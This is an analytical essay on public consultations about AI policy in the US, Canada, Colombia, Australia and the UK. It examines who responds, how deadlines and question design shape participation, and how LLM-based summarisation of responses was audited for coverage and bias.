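| Share of US adults who would write about copyright if they wrote at all (p) | How much likelier they must be to respond (k) |
|---|---|
| 95% | Equally likely |
| 50% | 19 times |
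| 10% | 171 times |
| 1% | 1,881 times |

In the last row, 1% of American adults supply 95% of the individual responses. The United States has roughly 266 million adults, so that 1% is about 2.7 million people. About one in 300 of them would have had to write, compared with about one in 565,000 of everyone else. Both rates are believable for a call that most people never heard of, if news of it spread among artists who feared for their income. So we can't tell from the 95% alone whether copyright is the main AI worry of nearly all Americans or of a small minority.

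The formula doesn't include the number of responses, so if OSTP had received ten times as many from the same kinds of people, the 95% would not have changed. With random samples, a larger one gives more accurate estimates. If OSTP had picked 9,313 adults at random and all of them had answered, its percentages would have had a margin of error of about one point. In 2020, 37,000 people filled in Statistics Canada's open online survey about the effects of COVID-19. Aaronson reports that the agency made very clear that they were not a representative sample.

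NTIA's call had the same problem on a smaller scale. Individuals made up 74% of respondents, but many of them had a direct stake in open models, and they favored openness much more than the people in the YouGov poll did. Four of the individuals lived outside the United States.

"Individual" only means that a person didn't write on behalf of an organisation. A developer whose business depends on free access to open models counts as an individual if she signs with her own name, even if she wants the same thing as a technology company. Carvão and colleagues' model classified a Microsoft engineer's comment as Big Tech, but they moved it to civil society because the engineer was expressing a personal opinion. That was reasonable, but it shows that a figure that looks like a measure of public opinion can include people who work in the industry.

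Comments can be useful even when the people who send them are unrepresentative, because a consultation isn't a vote. If an engineer spots a mistake in a draft rule, it doesn't matter whether she is typical. Who responds does matter when officials or journalists treat percentages of comments as public opinion. It also matters when nobody from an affected group writes, because officials may then never learn of a problem that only those people have noticed.

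### What the counts leave out

Pollsters often correct for a lopsided sample by weighting it. If too few low-income people answer, each one who does counts for more. That requires knowing respondents' incomes, which none of these studies reports. They don't report class or disability either, so they can't show whether the costs of taking part keep poorer or disabled people out of AI consultations more than others.

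For the United States and Australia, Aaronson and Moreno had to rely on how people described themselves. An "artist" might be a successful designer or a cleaner who draws at night. Tran and colleagues divide organisations into five types but put all individuals in one. Names and addresses are an unreliable guide to a person's background, and many people don't give them. A third of the individuals who wrote to NTIA were anonymous, as were 47 of the 161 in Australia's published submissions. In the Action Plan call, about 40% of individuals gave either no name or an obvious pseudonym. People may have stayed anonymous because they had something to lose, in which case the researchers know least about some of those who found it hardest to take part.

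Colombia's ministry asked respondents about disability, ethnicity and sex. Aaronson and Moreno report their sectors and areas of expertise instead, but with 73 people a breakdown by disability wouldn't have shown much. If 7% of Colombian adults have a disability, a random group of 73 would include about five disabled people on average, but two or fewer about 11% of the time. A count of two would therefore be weak evidence that the form or the nine-day window had put disabled people off.

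If a larger consultation asked such questions, researchers could at least compare its respondents with census data. To learn why people are missing, though, they would also have to ask people who didn't respond whether they had heard of the consultation and what stopped them from answering.

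## How do deadlines and question lists decide who can answer?

A government that holds a consultation chooses how long people have to answer and what to ask them. In Canada, critics said that bad choices about both had shut people out of a consultation on the national AI strategy. Many of the critics refused to take part, and some organised their own consultation.

### Thirty days and 26 questions

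On 24 September 2025, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised an updated strategy by the end of the year, "almost two years ahead of schedule". "We need to update and move quickly," he told a conference in Montreal (Global News, 2025). Two days later, the Government of Canada (2025) announced a 30-day "national sprint" to gather views, which ran from 1 to 31 October.

People could fill in a 26-question online survey or email a submission. The government also appointed a task force, which grew to 28 experts, to consult their networks and write reports. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) was in charge. Its summary of the results, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), reports over 11,300 respondents, more than in any earlier ISED consultation.

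Canada's month-long consultation received about 270 responses per million Canadians. Australia's 2023 consultation received 19 per million, though it stayed open twice as long. So a government can get a large response in a month, at least if its minister is in the news and people can answer through an online form.

Most respondents answered only a small part of the survey. ISED counted over 64,600 answers, fewer than six per respondent. Only 3,146 people gave an age group, and 5% of them were 65 or older, compared with nearly a fifth of all Canadians. Of the 3,132 people who said where their organisation was based, 7.6% chose Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live. Nunavut, the northern territory with a mostly Inuit population, doesn't appear in ISED's list. These gaps may partly reflect who was willing to give personal details, and the figures can't show whether the deadline,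 the online form or the subject kept people away.

### What a month rules out

Teresa Scassa, a Canadian law professor, writes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, "Short deadlines favour those with time and resources." She thinks they are especially hard on civil society organisations, small businesses and people who are already busy at work or at home.

Some arithmetic shows why. If a response takes H hours and a person has d days left, the number of hours she must find each week is

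w = 7 × H / d

The table uses the times assumed in the earlier example of NTIA's call, 2.75 hours for three questions and 15 hours for a full answer. Canada's survey probably took less time, but a serious written submission could easily take 15 hours.

| Days left | Weekly time for a short answer | Weekly time for a full answer |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (hears about a 31-day consultation two weeks late) | 1 hour 8 minutes | 6 hours 11 minutes |
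| 31 (Canada, October 2025) | 37 minutes | 3 hours 23 minutes |
| 63 (Canada, July to September 2026) | 18 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 125 (what the critics asked for) | 9 minutes | 50 minutes |

Almost anyone who hears about the consultation on the first day has time to write a short answer. Writing a full answer within a month takes most of a free evening every week, or nearly a full working day each week for someone who hears about it late. The deadline therefore matters most to people who want to give a full answer but aren't paid for the time it takes.

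Organisations may also have to wait for internal approval. Suppose a women's shelter needs two weeks to draft a submission, and the volunteer board that must approve it meets every six weeks. A 31-day consultation leaves 17 days after drafting, so the chance that the board meets in time is 17 in 42, or about 40%. A 63-day consultation leaves 49 days, so at least one meeting is certain to fall before the deadline. A trade association whose director can approve a draft the same afternoon doesn't have to wait for a meeting.

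The task force struggled with the timetable too. The government expected members to consult their peers and report within about a month, but their reports didn't come out until early February. Scassa calls the timelines "simply unrealistic" and points out that the public got no extension.

### What the questions were about

ISED organised the survey around eight themes. Three were about adopting AI, commercialising it and helping Canadian AI companies grow. The other five were research and talent, education and skills, infrastructure, security, and "safe AI systems and public trust". Someone who had lost a benefit because of a faulty algorithm could have written under the last theme, but most of the survey was about other topics.

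Jenna Fung of OpenMedia, a Canadian group that campaigns on internet policy, complained in *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that the government asked "almost nothing about the harms and risks" of AI. The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost argued in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that many of the questions took specialised knowledge to answer meaningfully, which was a barrier on top of the short deadline.

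People wrote about harm despite the business framing. BetaKit ran a keyword analysis of the responses and found that ethical harms came up about as often as economic growth. ISED also reported widespread worries about privacy, bias, lost jobs and the environment in its own summary. This is fairly good evidence that the questions didn't dictate the answers. But a keyword analysis only covers people who responded, so it would miss anyone who opened the survey, saw a question about scaling up Canadian companies and closed it.

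### The boycott

In October more than 160 organisations and individuals, many of them academics, signed an open letter to the ministers and the task force. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association published it as *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*. The signatories asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, make the task force more representative and rewrite the survey, which they said used "leading language". They said they had already been through a similarly flawed consultation on an earlier AI bill, which never became law.

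Others also objected to the make-up of the task force. A large group of Black academics wrote to the government because the task force had no Black members, although biased AI systems are a particular risk to Black Canadians. The government then added a Black law student, according to Scassa. CUPE (2025), a union of public employees, told Solomon that the membership appeared to favour commercial or institutional interests and asked for a range of unions to be included.

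The signatories refused to take part because they thought doing so would help validate a decision the government had already made. Ron Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, gave the same reason: "I don't want to lend credibility to such flawed processes by participating" (quoted in Citizen Lab's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?*, 2026).

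Deibert had the time and the knowledge to answer, but by answering he would have given up the ability to say that the government had not properly consulted people like him. The usual list of burdens on participants doesn't capture this loss well.

A boycott can also hurt people who never chose it. The signatories included Women's Shelters Canada, the Disability Justice Network of Ontario and a council of agencies that help immigrants settle. If such groups stay out, officials hear less about the people they work with, who are unlikely to fill in a survey about AI strategy themselves. The government can then publish results that contain fewer objections. The boycott may still be worth it if it changes how the government consults next time.

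OpenMedia signed the letter and also sent ministers and the task force a written submission on 5 November, five days after the deadline. It could respond quickly because it had surveyed its supporters in August, before the government announced the sprint, and already had 3,020 responses.

### Was the hurry necessary?

The government justified its speed by saying that Canada couldn't wait while the technology changed. This argument has some merit. According to Statistics Canada figures in ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026), the share of Canadian companies using AI rose from 12.2% to 19.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, a three-month delay would mean that almost another 2% of companies start using AI before the strategy appears.

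But the government launched the strategy behind schedule, on 4 June 2026, seven months after the consultation closed. If ISED had accepted answers until 2 February, as the signatories wanted, it would still have had four months before the launch. ISED published its summary of the responses in February. It had used AI models to help sort them, which it said was months faster than traditional methods.

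The minister gave up three months of public comment to meet a target that the government then missed by about five months, though in October 2025 nobody knew that the strategy would be late. A later deadline for comments might have delayed the launch too, because officials can't finish drafting until the comments are in, but they could have started with the early responses.

### The People's Consultation

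The critics had announced plans for their own People's Consultation on AI in the October letter. They opened it on 21 January 2026 and accepted submissions until 15 March, nearly eight weeks later. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada's 30-day rapid sprint* (2026) describes three ways to take part: a basic submission, an advanced one for people with relevant expertise, and a small community gathering. The organisers provided background material and a guide for running a discussion at work, at school or among neighbours. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) said the organisers welcomed everything from the results of such discussions to in-depth expert analyses.

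The organizers of the People's Consultation on AI received 65 submissions and sent them to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). One came from a group of Vancouver parents worried about AI in schools. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for mandatory equity and human rights assessments of public-sector AI. A research group called the AI Ethical Futures Lab held its own discussion and passed on a suggestion to tax corporations that benefit from AI.

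The People's Consultation, which gave people more time and help, got 65 submissions, while ISED's rushed consultation got over 11,300 survey responses, or 174 times as many. These totals are a poor guide to how much deadlines matter because they count different things. A survey response could be a few sentences, whereas a submission to the People's Consultation meant writing a whole document. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* reports that ISED also received close to 300 policy papers and other submissions from business groups, government bodies and NGOs. These are more comparable to the 65 submissions, and outnumber them by between four and five to one.

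One submission can also include the views of many people. OpenMedia's submission counted as one document but drew on 3,020 survey responses, more than a quarter of the number of people who answered the government. Nobody seems to have counted how many people took part in the discussions behind the 65 submissions, so the number of participants could be in the hundreds or the thousands. These people selected themselves too, and someone who ticks a box in OpenMedia's survey has contributed less than someone who writes to a minister.

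The government also had much greater reach, because the minister's announcements made the national news while the organisers relied on their own networks. People had more reason to answer the government too, because it was going to write the strategy and had not promised to use what the People's Consultation produced. Under the rule for when taking part is worthwhile, the People's Consultation offered a lower chance of changing the outcome (p), and its smaller burden (C) might not have made up for that. By January, many people who wanted to comment had also already done so.

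The Privacy and Access Council of Canada (PACC), which was on the organisers' side, said that more than half of the letter's signatories had committed to taking part. That would be more than 80, but only 65 submissions arrived, including those from people who hadn't signed. Some signatories may have written jointly, but some of the country's most motivated critics probably just didn't get round to it, even with eight weeks and a guide.

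Extra time and a guide are not enough to produce a large response when a consultation has no official standing and little publicity. But we can't tell from this comparison how many more people would have answered the government with a February deadline. To find out, ISED would have had to keep its survey open and compare the people who answered after October with those who answered before.

### Two months for AI transparency

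The Government of Canada (2026) ran its next AI consultation, on transparency, for nine weeks, from 23 July to 23 September 2026. This was double the time it had given people to respond on the whole national strategy, so even someone who took a two-week summer holiday had more time than before.

ISED's discussion paper is roughly 12,000 words long, so a fluent reader needs about 50 minutes to read it before answering anything. It lists four questions in each of the first four areas it covers. Most of these have several parts, and the 16 questions contain 31 question marks in total.

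ISED's questions are easier to start answering than NTIA's were. ISED opens the part on interacting with AI by asking when it matters most to people to be told that they are dealing with a machine, and why. Anyone who has used a customer-service chatbot can answer that. ISED gives the example of a Toronto man who negotiated by text with "Quinn" at a car dealership. Quinn offered him over $27,000 for his car, but an employee then told him that Quinn was a chatbot and that the car was worth at most $20,000 to the dealership. It paid the original offer after he went to the media. Later questions are for specialists, such as one on how to encourage companies to disclose incidents while addressing their concerns about confidentiality and liability.

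Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) also stated that the strategy "does not predetermine the outcomes" of this work, which at least on paper answers one of the complaints from 2025. But the scope was narrower. ISED had already picked five areas where it saw a lack of transparency, and invited views on other issues only if they related to transparency. A worker who thinks employers should never use AI to assess staff would again have had to fit her objection into a question about something else.

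Even a detailed breakdown of who answered couldn't show the effect of the extra month, because the subject, wording, season and amount of publicity also changed.

### Ways to let more people answer

The best-developed proposals for redesigning US consultations are in a concept paper that Cohen and colleagues wrote at Georgetown University after workshops with academics and regulators. They want agencies to involve the public while setting priorities, before anyone has drafted a rule. The LSE survey of British groups found that organisations already try to get involved early. An outsider who first hears of a rule when it is nearly finished has much less chance of changing it.

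Early consultation also has drawbacks. Without a draft, people have to imagine what the government might do, which is harder than objecting to specific wording. US agencies also have no general duty to respond to comments at that stage. And asking people early is no use if the main choices have already been made elsewhere. Both Canadian consultations were early, with no draft law attached, but the open letter's signatories still believed that the government had made up its mind.

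Plain-language summaries would help casual commenters most, since they spend most of their commenting time reading. Cohen and colleagues want agencies to simplify the wording and also explain how experts reached their conclusions, how sure they are and why they disagree. These explanations would help a tenant challenge an expert's claim as well as understand it. They would make the document longer, so a summary needs one page for everyone, followed by the detail for those who want it.

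Question lists can also be layered, as in the People's Consultation, which offered basic and advanced submissions. ISED's respondents in effect shortened the list themselves in 2025, answering fewer than six of the 26 questions on average. A government could plan for this by putting a handful of questions about people's experience first and marking the rest as optional. Officials might then treat the short answers as a count of opinions and the long ones as evidence. To prevent that, the short questions have to ask for details officials can use, such as which system a nurse was working with, what went wrong and how often.

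For outreach, Cohen and colleagues suggest mobile teams that include subject experts, and lasting partnerships with community organisations that already know the people an agency isn't reaching. Canada's experience suggests that publicity can increase the number of responses more than extra weeks do, but it is less encouraging about who responds. Colombia's science ministry publicised its call through its own accounts and heard mostly from academics. Spending more on publicity through those accounts would presumably have brought in more academics.

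From 2010, researchers at Cornell University tried several of these measures together on RegulationRoom, a website that hosted public discussion of real proposed rules, many of them from the US Department of Transportation. They divided each proposal into topics, explained these in plain language with links to the full text, and let people comment on the part that concerned them. Trained moderators replied to comments and asked for reasons or details, and the team sent the agency a summary of the discussion.

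In *Knowledge in the People* (2012), Cynthia Farina and others from the project argue that people without legal or technical training can supply "situated knowledge", or what they know from being in the situation a rule covers. A trucker may not be able to challenge an agency's cost estimate, but she can describe how a device would work in her cab and where drivers would find ways around it. People often share this knowledge as a story, and a moderator's follow-up question can draw out details an official can check.

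RegulationRoom is useful evidence that ordinary people can discuss complicated rules if somebody helps them. It is weaker evidence about who takes part, because its users chose to join and the team didn't randomly assign people to the website or the government's usual docket. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the moderators, who are expensive, and how much from the plain language, which is cheaper. The facilitation guide in the People's Consultation was meant to get some of the same benefit with volunteers.

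Cohen and colleagues also want each US agency to have an Office for Public Participation, led by a career civil servant who reports to the agency's senior leaders. They fear that without such a commitment, new tools will fade away, like the online forums for questions and petitions that the Obama administration piloted. They offer only proposals and report no trials of their own. They also warn that adding many participation requirements could leave agencies in "procedural gridlock".

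### What became of the 2023 White House guidance

The US government had briefly adopted a milder version of this programme. In an April 2023 executive order, President Biden told agencies to design opportunities for "equitable and meaningful participation", including by underserved communities. In July the White House office that reviews regulations followed with guidance titled "Broadening Public Participation and Community Engagement in the Regulatory Process".

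According to Holm and Goodwin, agencies were supposed to reach the public before the formal comment period, when people have the best chance of influencing a rule, and to use their twice-yearly lists of planned rules to start those conversations. Under the guidance, they were also to revise their internal policies on informal contact with outsiders to permit early meetings. The guidance also explained how to use the flexibility in the Paperwork Reduction Act when asking the public questions.

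The White House office held public training sessions on how to comment effectively, including one with live translation into Spanish, Mandarin and American Sign Language. In August 2024 it published a report with examples of what agencies had done. Such examples can show that agencies were able to follow the guidance, but not whether the mix of commenters changed. As far as is known, NTIA did little outreach for its call on open AI models, even though the guidance was in force when it published the call. However, the guidance was about regulations, and the call was only a request for comment.

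President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and his administration has since rescinded the measures on early engagement. Agencies had about 18 months to act on the guidance, less time than a major US regulation often takes to complete. An October 2024 draft that would have extended the approach beyond rulemaking was unfinished when Biden left office.

### Does consultation slow governments down too much?

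Since then both the United States and the European Union have cut back on public comment. According to *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026), the European Commission would normally allow 24 weeks for comments on an important proposal: four on its initial plan, 12 for a questionnaire and eight on the finished proposal. In 2025 it fast-tracked several packages of legislation. It dropped the questionnaire for some, and most didn't go through the usual comment period at the end. Instead it held online meetings called "reality checks", which were less open to individuals and drew mainly interest groups.

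In the United States, Trump told agencies in April 2025 to repeal regulations without taking public comments if recent Supreme Court rulings had made them unlawful. He relied on an exception in the Administrative Procedure Act that lets agencies skip public comment for "good cause". A month earlier, the health department had ended its decades-old practice of inviting comments on rules about grants and benefits, which the act exempts from its comment requirement.

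Some people outside the political right also want faster government, including the law professor Nicholas Bagley, in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), and the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, in *Abundance* (2025). They blame excessive procedure for making government ineffective. Rahman, in *Participation and Power*, sets out and then answers their concern that consultation procedures can slow down agencies that urgently need to act and give organised groups extra chances to block things. The standard example is local planning, where well-off homeowners turn up to meetings and stop new housing.

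To apply this argument to AI, suppose a US regulator wants to require developers to report serious incidents. A company that dislikes the idea can file hundreds of pages of objections, and can sue if the agency answers a significant one badly. Each extra procedural step gives the company another chance to challenge the rule, which may arrive years late even if it survives. Until then, the nurse and the tenant, for whose sake reformers want more consultation, go without its protection.

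This objection is serious, but it applies much more to some consultations than to others. The company's power comes from the duty to respond to comments, which courts enforce. Nobody could have sued to stop the Canadian strategy on the grounds that ISED had failed to answer a comment. A longer deadline there would have delayed the strategy by at most the three extra months and taken some staff time. Governments that want to act quickly could therefore still give people more time when comments have no legal force, as in most consultations on AI.

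Less public comment also probably doesn't mean less influence for organised groups. When the Commission dropped its questionnaires, interest groups still had the reality checks. Companies can get meetings with officials without a formal comment period, but most individuals can contribute only through the open call. Cutting it would therefore exclude many people who were never able to block anything.

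Balla and Bunea accept that public comment takes a lot of time and sometimes achieves little, but they argue for keeping it mainly because they think it makes policy more durable. If one government can change a rule quickly without hearing from anyone, the next can change it back just as quickly. Businesses investing under those rules then lose the certainty they need, which defeats the economic purpose that both the EU and the Trump administration give for speeding up. This argument should appeal even to people who care little about participation for its own sake. It also counts against the critics on the left, since faster procedures would help their opponents repeal rules as much as they would help the left make new ones.

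Rahman, who worked in the White House regulatory office under Biden, thinks the critics have identified a real problem but misjudged its cause. He argues that consultation causes delay largely because it comes at the end, when officials have already put months or years of work into a proposal. A successful objection is then very disruptive, so officials have good reason to treat consultation as a formality. Open meetings and open calls also attract whoever has the most time and money. He would rather bring in representatives of the affected groups at the start and give them a real share of the decision.

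One of Rahman's examples is the wage board, which several US states set up in the early twentieth century. Representatives of workers, employers and government set pay and conditions for a whole industry. An AI equivalent might bring nurses, patients, hospitals and developers together to write the rules for diagnostic systems. Rahman's examples show that such bodies can exist, but he doesn't measure whether they decide faster than an open consultation would. Companies would also have good reason to fight over who gets a seat.

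He also concedes more to the critics than his defence of participation might suggest. In his model for regional planning, a plan agreed by an inclusive body would override later chances to object, such as local boards and court review. That could save a great deal of time, but it would leave no second chance for groups that nobody had thought to invite, or for people who found out about the plan only when it began to affect them.

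## What happens to a comment once it is sent?

When a consultation closes, officials sort the responses, read them or process them with software, summarise them and decide what to do. A comment can drop out at any of these steps, and the person who wrote it usually can't tell where.

### Sorting and reading

Sorting often starts with duplicates, which can make up most of the comments. For *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (2026), Kim, Janssen and colleagues downloaded 9,438 comments on two US environmental proposals and discarded 6,923 (73%) as near-duplicates. The Department of Justice has an AI tool, Docketscope, that detects duplicate and computer-generated comments, groups comments by topic and picks out arguments that the agency must legally consider.

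Officials are likely to read a campaign's letter once for everyone who sent it unchanged, which seems fair. The risk is greater for someone like the animation artist who added a few details about their own work to a standard letter to OSTP, because software that treats the letter as a copy may discard the only new part.

People can still read every response to a consultation of moderate size. When the UK government consulted on copyright and AI, around 80 officials and analysts reviewed just over 11,500 responses, or about 144 each, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*. Canada's 2025 survey produced 64,600 answers, many of them presumably short. At a minute each, reading them would take 1,077 hours, or about three weeks for ten people. Categorising the answers and writing them up would take longer, so software saves time, but Canada could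 have managed without it.

### What three governments said back

NTIA published its report on open AI models in July 2024, four months after comments closed. According to Aaronson and Moreno, NTIA noted in the report that it had asked for comments but didn't show how they had influenced the report. Alan Davidson, NTIA's head, had said in his March speech, with six days left to comment, that the agency had "listened to concerns", but he didn't explain which ones.

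Colombia's science ministry published its final AI roadmap on 12 February 2024, six days after its consultation closed. That was long enough to read the 73 responses, but it left little time to rethink a national plan. The ministry wrote that citizens' feedback had "improved" the roadmap, and later told Aaronson and Moreno by email that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and used the relevant ones. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and didn't point out any changes. A one-page list would have been enough to show any changes the ministry made.

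Australia's government took five and a half months to respond and gave a much better answer. Its interim response matched concerns from the consultation with actions it planned to take. For example, some submissions had asked for specialised oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to design "guardrails" for AI and promised to look into a permanent one. It also responded to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual, among others.

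Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive, which seems a little harsh on Australia, although its government may have wanted an expert group anyway. Matching a measure to a comment shows that the two agree, not that the comment made a difference. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sets a higher standard for public deliberation, in which people must be able to trace the outcome back to the process. A consultation could come close by listing the main suggestions, what the government did about each, and why.

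Poor replies may help explain why only 32% of people in the OECD's figures expect their government to adopt opinions from a consultation, though even a government that replies well may reject them. The OECD also found that only 39% have high or moderately high trust in their national government, so some of the pessimism probably has little to do with consultations.

### How Canada used AI to summarise its survey

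ISED first used SimpleSurvey, a program that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment. It also built its own "classification pipeline" from four LLMs: Command A from the Canadian company Cohere, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The pipeline cleaned up the answers and sorted them into themes and sub-themes. Human reviewers checked the work at several stages. ISED then drafted its summary report partly by copying or paraphrasing the pipeline's text.

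ISED called the result "unbiased" and reported that the pipeline put at least 90% of answers into the right category. BetaKit pointed out that ISED didn't disclose its prompts or explain how it had judged success. Even if the figure is right, up to 6,460 answers could be misfiled. Random errors would hardly affect the main themes, but the pipeline could also fail completely on one kind of answer and still have a high overall success rate. If 2% of the answers rejected the premise of the question and the pipeline misfiled every one of them, its success rate could still be 98%.

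On the advice of outside experts, ISED used the task force's reports to refine its search for "meaningful minority opinions". This was an odd choice, since critics had objected to the task force because they thought it unrepresentative.

Attard-Frost thinks that peer reviewers would have severely scrutinised the method, and that using it was counterproductive for a strategy meant to build trust in AI. But ISED was open about having used AI, and it published enough material for outsiders to check the results. To check ISED's AI summaries of the task force's 32 reports, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) uploaded the reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for his own summaries. The survey answers are also available as a data file, which one researcher has used for a much more detailed check.

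### Which views the summaries missed

*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) audited ISED's six-sentence summaries of two topics: education and skills, and safe AI and public trust. The audit covered 5,253 records from 2,861 people, most of whom had answered on both topics. It left out French answers, so it can't show how well the summaries represented French speakers.

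In the revised paper, Mahajan reports that the official summaries covered people's answers better on average than random text of the same length. The difference was statistically significant with some embedding models but not with others. An embedding model is software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

The audit gives each person a coverage score, which is the similarity between their answer and the closest sentence in the summary:

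c = max over j of cos(e, s_j)

Here e is the list of numbers for the person's answer, and s_j is the list for sentence j of the summary. The cosine, cos, is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the first stands for teaching, the second for regulation and the third for rejecting AI. A summary has two sentences, "Schools should teach AI skills" (1, 0, 0) and "AI needs independent audits" (0, 1, 0). A teacher who wants AI lessons and some regulation writes an answer with the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). A parent who wants AI kept out of classrooms writes one with the embedding (0.28, 0, 0.96). Because each list has a length of 1, the cosine between any two of them is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

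| Answer | Similarity to "teach AI skills" | Similarity to "independent audits" | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Parent | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |

The parent gets some credit for writing about schools, but neither sentence comes near her main point.

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, came to the opposite conclusion about the average. Mahajan compared the official summaries with the texts of six randomly drawn participants, repeating the draw 2,000 times, and concluded that the summaries represented people worse than the random draws did. On education, the official summary had an average coverage of 0.514, against 0.565 for the random draws. On trust, it was 0.533 against 0.579.

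The change of comparison probably explains the reversal. Each participant's text combined answers to as many as three questions, so six of these texts could be much longer than a six-sentence summary and cover more subjects. Using random text of exactly the same length removes that advantage. The revised result is the one to cite, and it is much more favorable to the Canadian government.

The April version also classed 16.9% of people on education and 15.3% on trust as "excluded", which sounds worse than it is. People counted as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average. In any bell-shaped distribution about 16% of people fall below that line, however good the summary is. The useful question is which people fell below it, and here the April figures differ enormously between groups of similar answers:

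| Group of answers | Topic | Number of people | Share below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce skills for a digital economy | Education | 335 | 0% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Criticism of educational technology | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |

After the revision, poorly covered answers were still concentrated among those that criticised educational technology or expressed distrust of technology and oversight, while several other groups had few or none.

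The summaries make the finding plausible. On education, ISED wrote that respondents wanted AI taught at every level from kindergarten to university. It listed concerns about jobs, the environment and "cognitive dependency", but didn't mention that some people objected to using AI in education at all. On trust, it reported "strong skepticism toward generative AI" and linked this to demands for strict regulation, which doesn't reflect the view of people who also distrust the regulators.

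Coverage scores can be misleadingly high or low. They measure similarity of subject better than agreement, so "teach AI in every school" and "never teach AI in any school" might both score well against the same sentence. An answer can also score low because it is rambling or barely relevant, rather than because of a flaw in the summary. In the April version, the shortest fifth of answers scored about 0.04 lower than comparable longer ones. People with little time to write may have been less well represented, or the software may just have had less text to match.

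The audit also can't show that the LLMs caused the omissions. Nobody wrote a summary of the same answers without AI, and officials might have dropped the same views. The six-sentence limit wasn't the cause, though. Mahajan assembled summaries of the same length from respondents' own words and tested them on answers that hadn't been used to choose the text. These summaries had better coverage than ISED's, both on average and for the worst-covered answers. A minister might find them hard to read, but ISED could have used one to spot what its own summary had missed.

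### Does it matter who signs?

An LLM might also summarise a comment differently depending on who appears to have written it. To test this, Kim and colleagues took 182 comments from the two US proposals, removed any signs of the author's identity and added invented names and jobs. The names suggested different races and genders, and the jobs were either financial analyst or street vendor. Eight LLMs from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta then wrote over 106,000 summaries.

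Only the commenter's job made a consistent difference. When the same comment came from a street vendor, the summary was about 1% less similar in meaning to the original and its reading level was 0.7 school grades lower. Its tone was about 3% more positive, though the measure of tone fell slightly short of the team's standard for reliability. Gender had no effect, and the effects of race were inconsistent and seemed to depend on particular names.

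These effects are small, and part of the difference in reading level may come from the job titles. The formula for reading level counts syllables, and "financial analyst" has three more than "street vendor", which adds about 0.35 of a grade if a 100-word summary mentions the job once. But the gap also seemed to widen for poorly written comments. That is worrying if it holds up, because street vendors have probably had less practice at writing to regulators than financial analysts have.

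Spelling and grammar mistakes hardly affected the summaries. The strength and organisation of the argument mattered much more, which is encouraging for people who write in a second language and have something specific to report.

Kim and colleagues gave commercially available models a one-line instruction, so the systems that agencies use might do better or worse. The size of the effect varied between the companies' models. An agency could avoid most of the problem by removing names and jobs before giving the comments to the LLM, then restoring them for the officials who read the summaries and want to know who wrote the comments.

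The Canadian audit suggests that a commenter's viewpoint is a larger problem than their identity. In its April version, people who criticised educational technology had an average coverage score of 0.325, 37% below the average for the whole education topic. This isn't directly comparable with the street vendor's 1%, because the two studies measure different things. Still, an agency worried about fairness should probably check first whether its summary includes the people who reject its plans.

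### Evidence or votes?

A view can also appear in the summary but have little effect on the decision. ISED reported that Canadians wanted independent audits and "penalties for non-compliance". But the strategy that followed in June 2026 doesn't appear to require AI companies to comply with any of the certification or watermarking measures it describes, according to Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It*.

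Governments usually defend such choices on the principle that comments are evidence, not votes. An official should ask whether an argument is right, which doesn't depend on how many people repeat it. The principle also protects people who didn't take part. If numbers decided the outcome, the group best at organising letters would get its way over everyone who had never heard of the consultation.

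The UK's consultation on copyright and AI put this principle under a lot of pressure. It opened in December 2024 and set out several options for changing the law on training AI with copyrighted works. The government preferred to let developers use the works unless the owners opted out. In December 2025 it reported how people who used its online survey had answered:

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
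| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law unchanged | 7% |
| Allow training unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |

The percentages are based on the 10,112 survey responses, out of more than 11,500 responses in total, according to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025). About 8,900 people therefore chose licensing, and about 300 agreed with the government.

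Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigned against the government's plan, told Complete Music Update (2025) that the message "could not be clearer". The CLA, a British body that licenses copyrighted works and so stands to gain from a licensing rule, spoke of "overwhelming support".

But these people chose to respond, and many were encouraged to. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), rights holders ran a well-coordinated campaign. Over 3,000 responses were based on template letters. The templates alone don't account for the result, because even if 3,000 of them came through the survey and all chose licensing, 83% of the remaining survey responses did too. The figures don't show how people who make no money from copyright would have answered.

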